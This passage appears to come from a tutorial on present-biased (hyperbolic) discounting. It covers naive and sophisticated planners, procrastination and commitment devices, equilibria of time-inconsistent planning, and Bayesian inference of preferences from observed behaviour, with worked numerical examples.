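The same Saturday harms the naive person with a report to write just as much. If they can't write it on the third Saturday, they compare 5 with 6.5 on the second and write it then. If they can, they put it off until the fourth. Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, proved that, in general, an extra opportunity that goes unused can make only a naive person finish later and only a sophisticated person finish earlier.

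### How large the losses can get

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare outcomes by long-run utility, the valuation of an earlier self who has nothing to decide and weighs all periods equally. They show that if no single reward or cost is larger than X, a sophisticated person facing immediate costs loses at most X(1 − β)/β compared with somebody who has no present bias. With X = 100 and β = 0.9, that is about 11. The naive person can lose nearly 2X, or 200, for any β below 1, provided the task can be delayed for long enough. With immediate rewards, the naive person loses at most X(1 − β)/β, while the sophisticated person can lose nearly 2X.

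Each loss is the sum of small mistakes, so its size depends on how many the person can make. A naive person who faces a cost can decide to wait again and again, each time expecting to act next week. A sophisticated person knows when they will act if they wait, so they make the mistake only once. When there is a reward, the naive person makes one mistake, when they give in, but the sophisticated person reasons backward from the end, and each step adds another small loss.

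Computer scientists have extended the analysis of costs from a single act to tasks with many stages. They represent the task as a graph, where each point is a stage and each arrow is a step with a cost. The agent has to get from the first point to the last. A naive agent scores each path by multiplying the cost of the next step by 1/β and adding the true costs of the later steps. It takes one step along the path with the lowest total, then plans again from the new point.

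A simple graph shows how badly a naive agent can do. Suppose a job costs 1 if the agent does it now, and the cost rises by 10 per cent with every week of delay, up to a final date 52 weeks away. An agent with β = 0.9 compares a cost of 1 today with 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 for next week, and waits. The comparison is the same every week, so the naive agent does the job on the final date, at a cost of 1.1^52, or about 142 times the cost at the start. This ratio grows exponentially with the number of weeks the agent can delay.

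A sophisticated agent can't do this badly on any graph. Whatever the task, it pays at most 1/β times the cost of the cheapest path, and the proof is short. Let d(v) be the true cost of the cheapest path from point v to the end, and S(v) the true total that the sophisticated agent pays from v. At the end both are zero. Suppose we already know that S is at most d/β at every point after v. From v, the agent chooses the next point u that gives the lowest value of c(v, u)/β + S(u), where c is the cost of the step. Let w be the next point on the cheapest path. Then:

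S(v) = c(v, u) + S(u) ≤ c(v, u)/β + S(u) ≤ c(v, w)/β + S(w) ≤ c(v, w)/β + d(w)/β = d(v)/β

The first inequality holds because 1/β is above 1, the second because the agent prefers u to w, and the third by the assumption about later points. The bound can't be improved, because a sophisticated agent that can pay 1 now or slightly less than 1/β later will pay later. In the job with rising costs, the sophisticated agent with β = 0.9 knows it would wait in the week before the final date. It would therefore act in the week before that, and the pattern of waiting and acting alternates back to the first week. The agent does the job at once or a week late, depending on whether the number of weeks is even or odd.

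The bound applies to tasks in which every step has a cost and the agent has to finish, so it does not cover the person with the cinema ticket, whose reward is immediate.

The naive agent's exponential loss also requires the agent to be biased every week. Suppose that in one week out of ten, at random, the agent has no present bias. In such a week it compares 1 with 1.1 and does the job. The average cost over the year then falls from 142 to about 4.7.

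A naive agent who is free to give up may never finish. Suppose a tax return brings a refund of 20 some weeks after filing, and the effort of filing is equivalent to losing 8 this week, 11 next week and 14 the week after, which is the last before the deadline. With β = 1/2, filing now is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and filing next week is worth (20 − 11)/2 = 4.5, so a naive taxpayer waits. Next week, filing is worth 10 − 11 = −1 and filing in the last week is worth (20 − 14)/2 = 3, so they wait again. In the last week, filing is worth 10 − 14 = −4, and they let the refund go. If the deadline were this week, they would file now and be 20 − 8 = 12 better off. A sophisticated taxpayer foresees that they would never file later, so they file now even with the original deadline.

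### Smokers and savers

Most self-control problems involve repeated choices, where sophisticated people's behaviour is harder to predict. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example, again with β = 1/2, in which seeing a film is worth 6, 11 and 21 in three successive periods. A sophisticated person with one ticket uses it immediately, but with two tickets they use neither in the first period. They can see only one film per period, so if they wait, they have to use one ticket in the second period and one in the third, which forces them to see the best film. They value waiting at (11 + 21)/2 = 16, and going now at 6 + 11/2 = 11.5, because they would use the second ticket in the second period.

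If we read the tickets as dollars, this person spends the dollar if they have only one but saves both if they have two. With a slightly longer list of films, worth 12, 6, 11 and 21, they save more than someone with no present bias, who would see the first film and the last. The naive person behaves more predictably, and O'Donoghue and Rabin expect them to save too little in practically any model.

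Whether foresight makes people save more depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. O'Donoghue and Rabin trace this to Pollak's 1968 result that naive and sophisticated savers behave identically if utility is the logarithm of consumption. Sophisticated savers save more than naive ones if utility flattens out faster than the logarithm, and less if it flattens out more slowly. So teaching people about their own inconsistency would raise the savings of some and lower those of others.

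With addiction, foresight can help or hurt the same person. A naive smoker can put off quitting for years, always intending to stop tomorrow. Awareness should help here. Someone who could enjoy a drug in moderation may avoid it completely because they know they would lose control. But a person who is sure they will eventually become addicted may reason like the ticket-holder and start now. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe models in which a permanent price rise makes non-addicts buy more, because the high price makes them more confident that they won't get hooked. They guess that awareness helps more often than it hurts, but they don't prove this as a general rule.

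### Being partly right about oneself

Real people probably fall between the two extremes, knowing that they will be tempted but underestimating how much. We can model this by giving the planner a true β and a separate belief about the β of its later selves. The belief equals the true value for a sophisticated planner and 1 for a naive one.

In the four-Saturdays example, behaviour jumps from one extreme to the other as the person's belief about their own β changes. Their true β is 1/2, and what they do with the ticket depends on whether they expect to prefer 8 now to 13 a week later. The two are equal at a believed β of 8/13, or about 0.615. Anyone with a belief below this behaves as if fully sophisticated and sees the mediocre film, while anyone with a belief above it behaves as if fully naive and sees the great one.

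With the report, a person whose belief is below 0.615 also acts like the sophisticated one and writes it on the second Saturday, while a person whose belief is above 0.625 leaves it until the fourth. Between 0.615 and 0.625, the person misjudges themselves twice, but the errors happen to cancel out and they do what someone without present bias would do. At 0.62, they expect to put off the report on the second Saturday (5 is more than 0.62 × 8) and write it on the third (8 is less than 0.62 × 13). On the first Saturday, missing the third film feels like a loss of 4, so they write the report then.

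Small mistakes about one's own β can also cause large losses. Suppose a job takes 100 units of effort and must be done within a year, and each day of delay adds 10 to a fine that the person pays only at the end. With a true β of 0.8, the person would rather wait two days than act now, since 0.8 × 120 = 96, but would rather act now than wait three days, since 0.8 × 130 = 104. If they know their β, they do the job within the first three days.

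If they think their later selves have a β of 0.85, they expect those selves to tolerate a delay of one day at most, because 0.85 × 120 = 102, which is more than 100. They therefore predict that a later self will do the job tomorrow or, at worst, the day after. They're willing to wait that long, so they do. They make the same prediction every day until the last, when they owe a fine of 3,650 on a job that takes 100 units of effort. They had recognised three-quarters of their own bias, yet they paid as much as a fully naive person would have.

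### Paying to tie one's own hands

A person who expects to misbehave will sometimes pay to prevent it. On the first Saturday, the sophisticated ticket-holder expects to get 3 and values the Depp film at 6.5, so they would pay up to 3.5 immediately for a ticket valid only on the fourth Saturday. The naive one would pay nothing, because they expect to wait for the Depp film anyway. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore treat alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that some people are at least partly sophisticated.

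A sophisticated person who procrastinates may not want a commitment device. On the first Saturday, the person with the report would pay nothing for one, because they will write the report on the second Saturday and that is now what they want. Only the week before would they have paid to get it done on the first. So a device has to be offered before the temptation starts, and a shop that sells them too late would wrongly conclude that nobody needs one.

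A commitment device can make things worse for someone who is only partly aware of their future change of mind. Getting up at seven was worth −1 to the early riser, and beta-delta preferences with β = 1/2 give the same value, −6 + 5 = −1. Suppose the early riser believes their β is 0.55, which would make getting up worth −6 + 5.5 = −0.5. In the evening they promise to pay a friend 0.75 on the spot if they sleep in. They don't promise more because they might be ill. They expect to get up, since losing 0.5 is better than losing 0.75. In the morning, though, getting up is worth −1, so they sleep in and pay. A naive person would have slept in without promising anything, and a sophisticated one would have promised more than 1 and got up.

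Deadlines have a different drawback, because they limit justified delay as well as procrastination. Hyndman and Bisin (2021), in *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, model a task whose burden changes randomly over time, so that even a time-consistent person should wait until it falls below some threshold. They show that without a deadline, sophisticated hyperbolic discounters behave as if they were time-consistent.

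A deadline can raise the average cost of doing a job. For example, a job costs 4 on a quiet day and 16 on a busy one, the two are equally likely, and a person with four days to do it learns each morning which kind of day it is. Someone who does the job on the first quiet day has an average cost of 4.75. A person with β = 0.9 does this without any help, and a deadline of one day would raise their average cost to 10.

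A person with β = 1/2 waits too long. Whether naive or sophisticated, they would rather put the job off on a quiet first or second day, and they pay 7 on average. No deadline helps them. If it is two or three days away, they still pay 7, and if it is today, they pay 10. They need a commitment to act on the first quiet day, whenever that comes, which is harder to enforce than a date.

### Do later selves prefer a naive predecessor?

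So far we've mostly judged outcomes from the point of view of the first self or an imaginary long-run one. A footnote in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* also considers the later selves. If commitment devices are available, the first self does better by being sophisticated, which according to the footnote is equivalent to the later selves doing better if the first self is naive. On this view, a commitment device just moves value from later selves to an earlier one.

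We can check this on Bob's walk. If he is naive, he eats a donut at step 5 and regrets it at step 6. If he is sophisticated, he eats the salad at step 9 and benefits at step 10. The table gives the value of both outcomes to the self at each step, counting only what is still to come.

| Self at step | Naive walk, donut | Sophisticated walk, salad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
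| 4 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | −10 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |

Only the selves at step 4, beside the donut shop, and step 5, eating the donut, would rather have had a naive predecessor. The selves at steps 1, 2 and 7 prefer the salad, like the planner, and the self at step 9 is indifferent. The footnote is therefore right only about the selves at steps 4 and 5, whom the commitment restrains.

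In the report example, the claim fails for every self. On the first Saturday, the sophisticated person expects a loss that feels like 2.5, while the naive person is heading for one that feels like 6.5. On the second Saturday, the figures are 5 and 6.5. By the third, the sophisticated person has finished the report, and the naive person will still miss the Depp film.

In the ticket example, naivety is better for every self except the fourth, who gets nothing either way. The first self values the naive person's great film at 4 and the sophisticated person's mediocre film at 3, and the second and third selves get 4 and 8 instead of nothing. But the footnote assumed a commitment device, and here the first self gains from naivety too. If the sophisticated person can buy a ticket valid only on the fourth Saturday, we are back to Bob's case, in which only the third self loses. O'Donoghue and Rabin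 have a more general result. With immediate costs, a sophisticated person never chooses a course of action that all their selves could agree to improve on, though a naive person may, and with immediate rewards only the sophisticated person may do so.

### Help from outside

A friend or an employer who knows about the bias can sometimes correct it with a small, well-timed treat. On the first Saturday, the person with the report prefers waiting by only 0.5. An immediate treat worth slightly more than that gets the report written, so the naive person loses 3 instead of 13. The same treat on the third Saturday would do nothing, because by then the person prefers waiting by 1.5. With the ticket, a treat worth a little over 1.5 for skipping the great film on the third Saturday gets both types to the Depp film. The sophisticated person becomes patient from the first week because they know that the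 treat is coming.

Researchers have looked for general methods of designing such help. According to *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2025), earlier work on tasks in which a person makes gradual progress towards a goal found explicit formulas for a beta-delta agent's behaviour and used them to derive the best interventions. That work assumed that δ = 1, so a reward a year away counts for as much as one next week, which is a poor fit for long projects. Akagi and Kurashima show that explicit formulas for the agent's behaviour can still be found without this assumption.

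Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, also consider interventions by an AI system, which nudges people towards a goal and has to learn quickly which nudges work. Designers of such systems usually model the person as an exponential discounter because the mathematics is easier, despite the evidence that people discount hyperbolically. This may be harmless for a single decision, since some exponential factor will reproduce almost any one choice between a sooner and a later reward. But no exponential factor could reproduce Bob's walk to the farther donut shop, so a system that relied on exponential discounting would have no reason to nudge him towards the side street.

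## Does the recursion always have exactly one answer?

The sophisticated planner chooses by predicting what its later selves will do, and each of them chooses the same way. In the examples so far, this chain of predictions ended at the café table or on the fourth Saturday. Without a last step, the program never finishes, and the planning problem can have several answers.

### Working backwards from the last step

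If a problem must end within a fixed number of steps, a sophisticated policy always exists, and Skalse and Abate prove it by building one. They sort the states by the longest path from each state to the end. In the dinner example, that path is one step from the café, two from the shop door and the back street, and three from the start. One step from the end, there is no later choice to predict, so the planner takes the act with the highest reward. Two steps from the end, the later choices are already known, so the planner can value each act at delay 0 and take the best. It works backward in this way to the start.

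This is backward induction, and it produces a deterministic policy that depends only on the state. Such a naive policy always exists too. A resolute policy also exists, but it may have to depend on the time as well as the state, as it did for the agent choosing between 2 immediately and 3 one step later.

### When a later self is indifferent

Backward induction gives a single answer unless two acts tie. Suppose the café dinner is worth exactly 14. At the shop door, the donut is worth 7 and the dinner 14/2 = 7, so the self there is indifferent. The self at the start prefers the dinner, which it values at 14/3 ≈ 4.67, to the donut, which it values at 3.5.

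| What the indifferent self does | Short route | Long route | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the donut | 3.5 | 4.42 | long |
| Tosses a coin | 4.08 | 4.42 | long |
| Walks on | 4.67 | 4.42 | short |

All three rows describe sophisticated planners with the same preferences. Under exponential discounting the tie would be harmless, because two options that are equally good at the door would also be equally good from the start.

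Skalse and Abate use a similar example to show that the average of two sophisticated policies need not be sophisticated. Averaging the first and last rows gives a planner that takes the short route half the time and, when at the door, buys the donut half the time. But the short route is then worth 4.08, so the planner should never take it. They restore uniqueness by requiring the planner to give tied acts equal probability, which the softmax rule already does.

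An earlier self can have a reason to create an exact tie. Suppose the planner can pay in advance for a better dinner, and the price rises smoothly with quality. Any dinner worth more than 14 will get the later self past the donut shop. If the later self buys the donut when indifferent, a dinner worth exactly 14 fails, and for every dinner that works there is a slightly cheaper one that also works, so the planner has no best choice. Robert Pollak defined the sophisticated plan in 1968 by a backward calculation of this kind, and in 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari pointed out that the calculation can break down when choices vary continuously.

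Peleg and Yaari proposed looking for an equilibrium among the selves instead. An intrapersonal equilibrium is a choice for each time-t self such that no self gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Backward induction produces such an equilibrium when it works, and the definition also applies when there is no last step to start from.

### A task without a deadline

Suppose a person loses 1 unit of utility when they do a task, and another 0.4 later on for each step they delay it. They have β = 1/2 and no other discounting. Doing the task now feels like a loss of 1, while doing it d steps from now feels like a loss of 0.5 × (1 + 0.4d).

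| Steps until the task is done | Cost as felt now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.1 |

The person will put up with a delay of two steps but not three. When the sophisticated program runs on this problem, `choose('undone', 0)` calls `worth`, which calls `choose('undone', 0)` again. The cache doesn't help because the first call hasn't finished.

We can still look for an equilibrium. A self waits if a later self will do the task within two steps, and otherwise does it now. So if one self would do the task, the next two would wait and the one after them would do it. The first self who would act can be at step 0, 1 or 2. This gives three equilibria in which nobody randomises, and the person does the task at a different step in each. The example follows O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), which proves that a sophisticated person facing such a task may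 delay briefly but never indefinitely.

A programmer can get a single answer by ending the recursion at some distant step T, when the person has to do the task. By backward induction, the self at T acts, the two before it wait, the one before them acts, and so on, so the choice at step 0 depends on the remainder when T is divided by 3. If T is 999, the person does the task now. If T is 1,000, they wait one step, and if it's 1,001, they wait two. A deadline that far away would normally hardly matter, but here moving it by one step changes when the person does the task.

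The naive planner doesn't have this difficulty, but it does much worse. It plans to do the task next step, at a felt cost of 0.7, then makes the same comparison at the next step and waits again. It does the task only if there is a deadline, and then only at the end.

### Which equilibrium?

The self at step 0 would most like the equilibrium in which the task gets done at step 1, but it's unclear whether it can choose that one. Lattimore and Hutter discuss this question for an agent that looks two steps ahead and can cash in a rising prize. That agent also has more than one equilibrium. In one, it cashes in at odd steps and collects 1/2 immediately. In the other, it cashes in at even steps and collects 2/3 one step later. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can pick the better equilibrium by waiting, since it moves first.

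But every later self could use the same argument. In the task example, the self at step 0 waits because it expects the self at step 1 to act. The self at step 1 would then prefer the equilibrium in which the self at step 2 acts, so it would wait too. If each self may pick its favourite equilibrium, the task never gets done, and the sophisticated planner behaves exactly like the naive one.

O'Donoghue and Rabin rule out endless delay by requiring a person's beliefs about any future date to stay the same over time. Someone who waits today because they expect to act tomorrow can't wait again tomorrow because of a new belief about the day after. This requirement doesn't determine which of the three sets of beliefs the person starts with. Lattimore and Hutter say that how players select among such equilibria is surprisingly understudied, and they count the problem as another reason to avoid time-inconsistent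 discounting altogether.

In a fourth equilibrium, every self does the task with probability 0.4. The average delay after waiting is 1/0.4 = 2.5 steps, so waiting feels like 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1, the same as acting. This is the only equilibrium in which the choice depends on the state alone, since the other three require the person to count steps. O'Donoghue and Rabin set it aside because it can't arise from a long but finite deadline.

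### Savers who could do almost anything

Banning step-counting does not guarantee a single answer. In *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, Krusell and Smith (2002) study a consumer with beta-delta preferences who lives forever, faces no risk, and divides their wealth each period between spending and saving. Even when saving may depend only on current wealth, they find a continuum of equilibria, with different savings paths and different long-run levels of wealth.

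The savings rules are step functions defined by a rising series of wealth levels. A consumer between two levels saves exactly enough to start the next period at the upper one. Saving slightly more is pointless because the next self will spend the extra, and saving slightly less leaves the next self on the lower step, where it will aim for a lower target. This works because a self exactly at one of the levels is indifferent between staying there and moving up to the next one, while the self before it strictly prefers it to move up. The earlier self has that preference because it doesn't apply β between two future periods. Different series of wealth levels produce different equilibria.

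For a consumer who earns a fixed gross return R on savings, Krusell and Smith's construction works if R is between 1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ) and 1/(βδ). With δ = 0.95 and β = 0.8, that covers interest rates from 6.6 to 31.6 per cent a period, and at any rate in this range the consumer's wealth could settle at any level. As β approaches 1, the range shrinks to a single rate, 5.3 per cent. Krusell and Smith note that how much the consumer saves has a well-defined answer when the horizon is finite, but when it is infinite they can't rule out that two identical people in identical situations behave differently.

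Some infinite problems have a single equilibrium. Vieille and Weibull (2002), in *Uniqueness in infinitely repeated decision problems*, give a sufficient condition for this when the person faces the same decision repeatedly.

### Is there always at least one?

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists for any discount function, including one that changes with age, provided there are finitely many acts and observations at each step and the total contribution of far-off rewards shrinks to zero. Hyperbolic weights don't guarantee the last condition, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The rewards have to shrink too.

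The existence proof cuts off the problem at later and later dates and finds an equilibrium for each cut-off by backward induction. These equilibria may not converge, but some subsequence always does, and its limit is an equilibrium of the endless problem. In the task example, the cut-offs 0, 3, 6 and so on lead to the equilibrium in which the person acts at once, while 1, 4, 7 and so on lead to the one in which they wait a step.

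Skalse and Abate prove that a sophisticated policy depending only on the state exists for problems that are certain to end eventually but have no fixed last step, such as tossing a coin until it lands heads. This equilibrium may have to randomise. In their example, a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 can take a reward of 1 and almost certainly face the same choice two steps later, or it can set off towards a reward of 100 that arrives after 29 steps. Setting off is worth 100/30 = 3.33. If the agent expects always to take the 1, taking it now is worth about 3.01, so it should set off. If it expects to set off next time, taking the 1 first is worth about 4.1, so it should do that instead.

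Skalse and Abate conclude that every sophisticated policy in this problem is random, but their argument covers only policies that use the same probabilities on every visit. An agent that counts its visits can set off on every 34th one and take the 1 on all the others. On the 33 visits in between, delaying is worth more than 3.33, and on the 34th it is worth slightly less. As in the task without a deadline, the agent can either count or randomise.

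Results for other problems are similar. *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* (2017) studies an agent that watches a random process and chooses when to stop it. The paper gives an example where the discount function falls very fast and no equilibrium exists, and proves that one does exist if the agent becomes less impatient about more distant delays, as hyperbolic discounters do. For Markov decision processes more generally, *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that an equilibrium generally exists if the selves may randomise, which time-consistent agents never need to do. This holds even where no equilibrium exists without randomness.

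### What noise changes

The softmax rule makes every choice somewhat random, which removes the problem of ties. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, treat the noise as passing tastes that the agent knows about but an observer doesn't. If the decision problem has a last step, the probability of each choice is unique. If it doesn't, they prove that an equilibrium depending only on the state exists, but they can't rule out others.

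In the task example, the softmax rule of Evans and colleagues gives exactly one equilibrium that depends only on the state. As α rises, the probability that each self does the task falls from 48% at α = 1 to 43% at α = 10 and 41% at α = 50, approaching the 40% of the noise-free random equilibrium. The 2023 proof for Markov decision processes similarly starts with noisy equilibria and lets the noise shrink to zero.

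Enough noise also removes the dependence on a distant deadline. At α = 1, the chance of doing the task at step 0 is 43% if the deadline is one step away, 45% if it is two and 47% if it is three, and it soon settles at 48%. The effect of the deadline eventually dies out for α up to about 13, but not at α = 50. There, however distant the deadline, the person does the task at once with a probability of about 99% if T is a multiple of 3, and less than 1% otherwise.

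Even a unique equilibrium can be hard to compute. A natural method is to guess how the later selves will act, work out the best response, and use that as the next guess. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, show that this converges to the only equilibrium if discounting is strong enough for the amount of noise. The method fails in their example of an agent that loses 2 at every step until it leaves, and can give up 4a to leave with probability a. The agent's discount function is the average of 0.99^d and 0.01^d, and there is very little noise.

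If the agent guesses that its later selves will stay, it values being stuck at the next step at about −51, so it leaves. If it guesses that they will leave, it values being stuck at only −3, which is better than the −4 from leaving now, so it stays. The guesses alternate between these two forever. In the unique equilibrium, each self leaves about 49% of the time, but the method moves away from this equilibrium even when it starts very close to it.

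### Continuous time

In continuous time, each self controls only an instant, so changing one self's action has no effect. Economists and mathematicians therefore let a self deviate for a short interval, divide its gain by the interval's length, and let the length shrink to zero. In an equilibrium, no self can gain from such a deviation.

Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, derived an equation for these equilibria under non-exponential discounting. It resembles the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, which is the continuous-time version of valuing a state by the best act available. The ordinary equation depends only on the value a moment from now. Theirs has an extra term that depends on the whole future, because the next self's valuation uses the wrong discount weights for the present self. They proved that solutions exist locally. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008),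 in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, also showed that there are several equilibria in a model of a government that weighs the welfare of successive generations.

Later work covered many other sources of inconsistency, but Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo point out that most general results showed only that a smooth solution to certain equations, if one exists, is an equilibrium. That leaves open whether a solution exists and whether every equilibrium solves the equations. For agents whose preferences depend on their current state, such as an investor whose target moves with their wealth, they derive a system of equations that characterises the equilibrium without requiring a smooth solution. Non-exponential discounting is a special case, in which time is part of the state.

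Their equations track a family of values, one for each reference state from which the agent might judge the future, and each self uses the value for the state it is in. The program's store does the same in discrete time by keeping a separate entry for each state at each delay.

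## Can an observer tell which kind of planner produced the behaviour?

So far we have worked out what a planner does, given its rewards and discounting. An observer who sees someone walk past one donut shop and eat at another has to work backwards, from the behaviour to what that person values and whether they knew they would give in.

### Running the planner backwards

Evans and colleagues treat this as Bayesian inference. They describe a planner by its utilities, its beliefs about the world, its discount constant k, its noise level α and its type, which records whether it discounts at all and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. If θ stands for one setting of all these, then

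P(θ | acts) ∝ P(acts | θ) · P(θ)

The prior P(θ) is how plausible the observer finds θ before seeing any acts. The likelihood P(acts | θ) is the probability that planner θ would do what the observer saw. To calculate it, the observer runs the planner's program with the settings in θ and multiplies the probabilities of the observed acts. Evans and colleagues used uniform priors over bounded ranges, divided the ranges into a grid and computed every case.

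The method works only if the program gives one probability for each act. If a planner has three equilibria, as in the task without a deadline, the observer also has to guess which one the person is in. Evans and colleagues avoid this problem because their walks have a last step and their planners choose with noise.

In the dinner example, suppose the observer knows that k = 1, α = 10 and a donut is worth 7. They think the café dinner is worth either 12 or 6, that the person is either naive or sophisticated, and that all four combinations are equally likely. The program gives these likelihoods:

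| Dinner worth | Planner | Short route, donut | Long route, dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | naive | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 12 | sophisticated | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 6 | naive | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | sophisticated | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the person takes the short route and buys a donut, the observer should think it 67% likely that the dinner is worth only 6, and 64% likely that the person is naive. Someone who prefers donuts would also take the short route, so the observer learns little about whether the person is naive or sophisticated. If the person takes the long route, the observer can be 92% sure that they are sophisticated and almost certain that the dinner is worth 12, because nobody who prefers donuts would take a longer route to avoid them.

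The streets in the 2016 paper include a second, nearer donut shop, which makes the naive walk informative too. Someone who only wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop. The program therefore infers from Alice's walk that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a donut, or she wouldn't have set off for it, but not enough to resist the donut on the way.

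Often the observer learns how two quantities are related without learning the value of either. In the dinner example, a sophisticated planner without noise takes the long route if the dinner is worth between 9.8 and 10.5 when k = 0.5, between 11.25 and 14 when k = 1, and between 12.9 and 21 when k = 2. An observer who sees the detour can infer that if the person values the dinner highly, they also discount steeply, since otherwise they would have walked straight past the donuts.

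### Comparing the program with human judges

Evans and colleagues invented the walkers, so they had no independent record of what the walkers valued. They compared the program's inferences with people's, assuming that people are good at working out each other's preferences in familiar situations. Other evidence suggests that people do this by inverting a model of how others choose. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* reports that such a model predicted participants' inferences, and that participants did not expect the people they watched to be perfect maximisers.

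In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups judged walks like Alice's and Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. They then rated, from 1 to 3, the four explanations that people had given most often in a pilot study. Giving in to temptation got the highest rating for Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth's. Wanting variety, or simply liking donuts or long walks, got lower ratings. But what the participants knew beforehand had already made the main rival explanations unlikely, namely that the walker was misinformed or didn't like the café.

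The second experiment allowed those rival explanations again. Participants saw no earlier walks and didn't know whether the walker was well informed. The two donut shops could now differ in quality, and a noodle shop on Beth's route was closed. The researchers asked 31 people to explain Alice's walk and 40 to explain Beth's in their own words, then sorted the answers into categories.

People now ranked time inconsistency below false beliefs and plain preferences as an explanation. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearer donut shop was open, or might have liked the farther one more. Beth might have been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The program's ranking was similar only in that, of the four properties it scored, it put the same one last as people did.

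The program ranks time inconsistency low because a tempted planner behaves like this only if its utilities fall in a narrow range. Suppose the back street in the dinner example also has a closed noodle shop, and the noodles and the dinner could each be worth anything from 0 to 20. A sophisticated planner with k = 1 takes the back street only if the dinner is worth between 11.25 and 14, which covers 14% of the range. Someone who doesn't discount, and wrongly thinks the noodle shop is open, takes the back street whenever the noodles beat both the donut and the dinner by more than 0.25, which happens 43% of the time. If the observer initially thinks a false belief and sophistication are equally likely, then after seeing the walk they should think a false belief is about three times as likely as sophistication.

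In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same walker on three occasions. The walker ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's roundabout route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. The probability rises if the prior makes very noisy planners less likely. A version of the program without time inconsistency infers that the walker prefers donuts and can explain the café visit only as noise. Its predictions about what the walker will do next are therefore vague.

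Of the 50 people, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues give a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points, which includes 50%. That interval may be too narrow, since 50 yes-or-no answers would normally give a margin of about 14 points. So the result doesn't show that people lean towards the café as the program does. It does count against the idea that people assume someone likes best whatever they choose most often, because then nearly everyone would have said donuts.

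### Ten days to do one task

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* has an example in which assuming that people are time-consistent leads to a bad mistake. A person has ten days to do a task. Doing it costs 1 and brings a reward R the next day, and R shrinks by 0.1 for each day of delay. The person waits eight days, does the task at the last opportunity and collects the reward on the tenth day.

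The observer knows the costs and has to infer the rest. R is equally likely to be 0.5 or any whole number from 2 to 8, and α could be anything from 0.1, which makes choices almost random, to 1,000. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* compares two observers who see the person's choices day by day. One assumes that the person doesn't discount. The other also allows for naive hyperbolic discounting, with k equally likely to be 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.

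With two days left, the first observer assigns a probability of 0.005 to the person doing the work at the last minute. Someone who doesn't discount and makes no errors will do the task on the first day or never, because the reward only shrinks. Only one of the eight possible rewards, 0.5, makes never doing it the right choice. The other explanation for the waiting is noise, but someone choosing at random would wait eight times in a row in only one of 256 cases. The observer is therefore almost sure that the person doesn't care about the task.

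The second observer gives about 0.2. Counting cases and ignoring noise gives a similar figure. Of the 40 combinations of R and k, 16 lead a naive planner to wait on all eight days. In 12 of those 16, the planner never does the task. In the other four, or 0.25 of the 16, it does the task at the last opportunity. These four are R = 4 with k = 2, and R = 6, 7 or 8 with k = 4.

With R = 4 and k = 2, for example, working on the first day is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 and working on the second is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so the planner waits. It waits again each day until the ninth, when the reward has fallen to 3.2 and working is worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, slightly better than giving up.

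Four of the 16 combinations give a probability of 0.25, which the noisy planners lower a little. The probability is this low because the other 12 combinations include people who really don't care and people who discount so steeply that the task never seems worth doing. It depends a lot on the prior. Without k = 4, only one of the eight remaining combinations would do the task, which gives 0.125.

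When the person then does the work, the first observer has to change their mind completely and conclude that the person is extremely noisy and that the reward is far above the cost. But nearly random choices are almost no evidence of what someone wants, so the estimate of R mostly goes back to the prior, whose average is 4.4. The second observer hardly changes their estimate of the noise. They raise their estimate of R, because people who care little about a task don't do it at the last minute. In the count without noise, the average R rises from 3.0 for the 16 combinations to 6.25 for the four.

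The book's second observer considers only naive discounters. Adding sophisticated ones would not help explain the delay, because a sophisticated planner with any of those four combinations does the work by the third day.

In a blog post on using behaviour to learn human values, Steinhardt and Evans describe a nine-day version of the example. After six days of waiting, the observer who assumes that people don't discount is very confident that the person doesn't care. Steinhardt and Evans also warn that a system can predict someone's acts well without understanding what they want. Suppose a person does something boring for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that concludes the person likes boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A system that understands the goal but makes small errors about how the person pursues it could easily predict less accurately.

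### Delay that has nothing to do with discounting

Naive discounting is only one possible cause of finishing late. Chebolu and Dayan argue that procrastination comes in several types with different causes. They simulated when people would finish a task if those people discounted exponentially, discounted inconsistently, or were waiting for a more interesting task to come up. As we saw earlier, a time-consistent person should sometimes wait for a quiet day. The first observer could be sure that a consistent person would work on the first day, but only because the work took the same effort every day.

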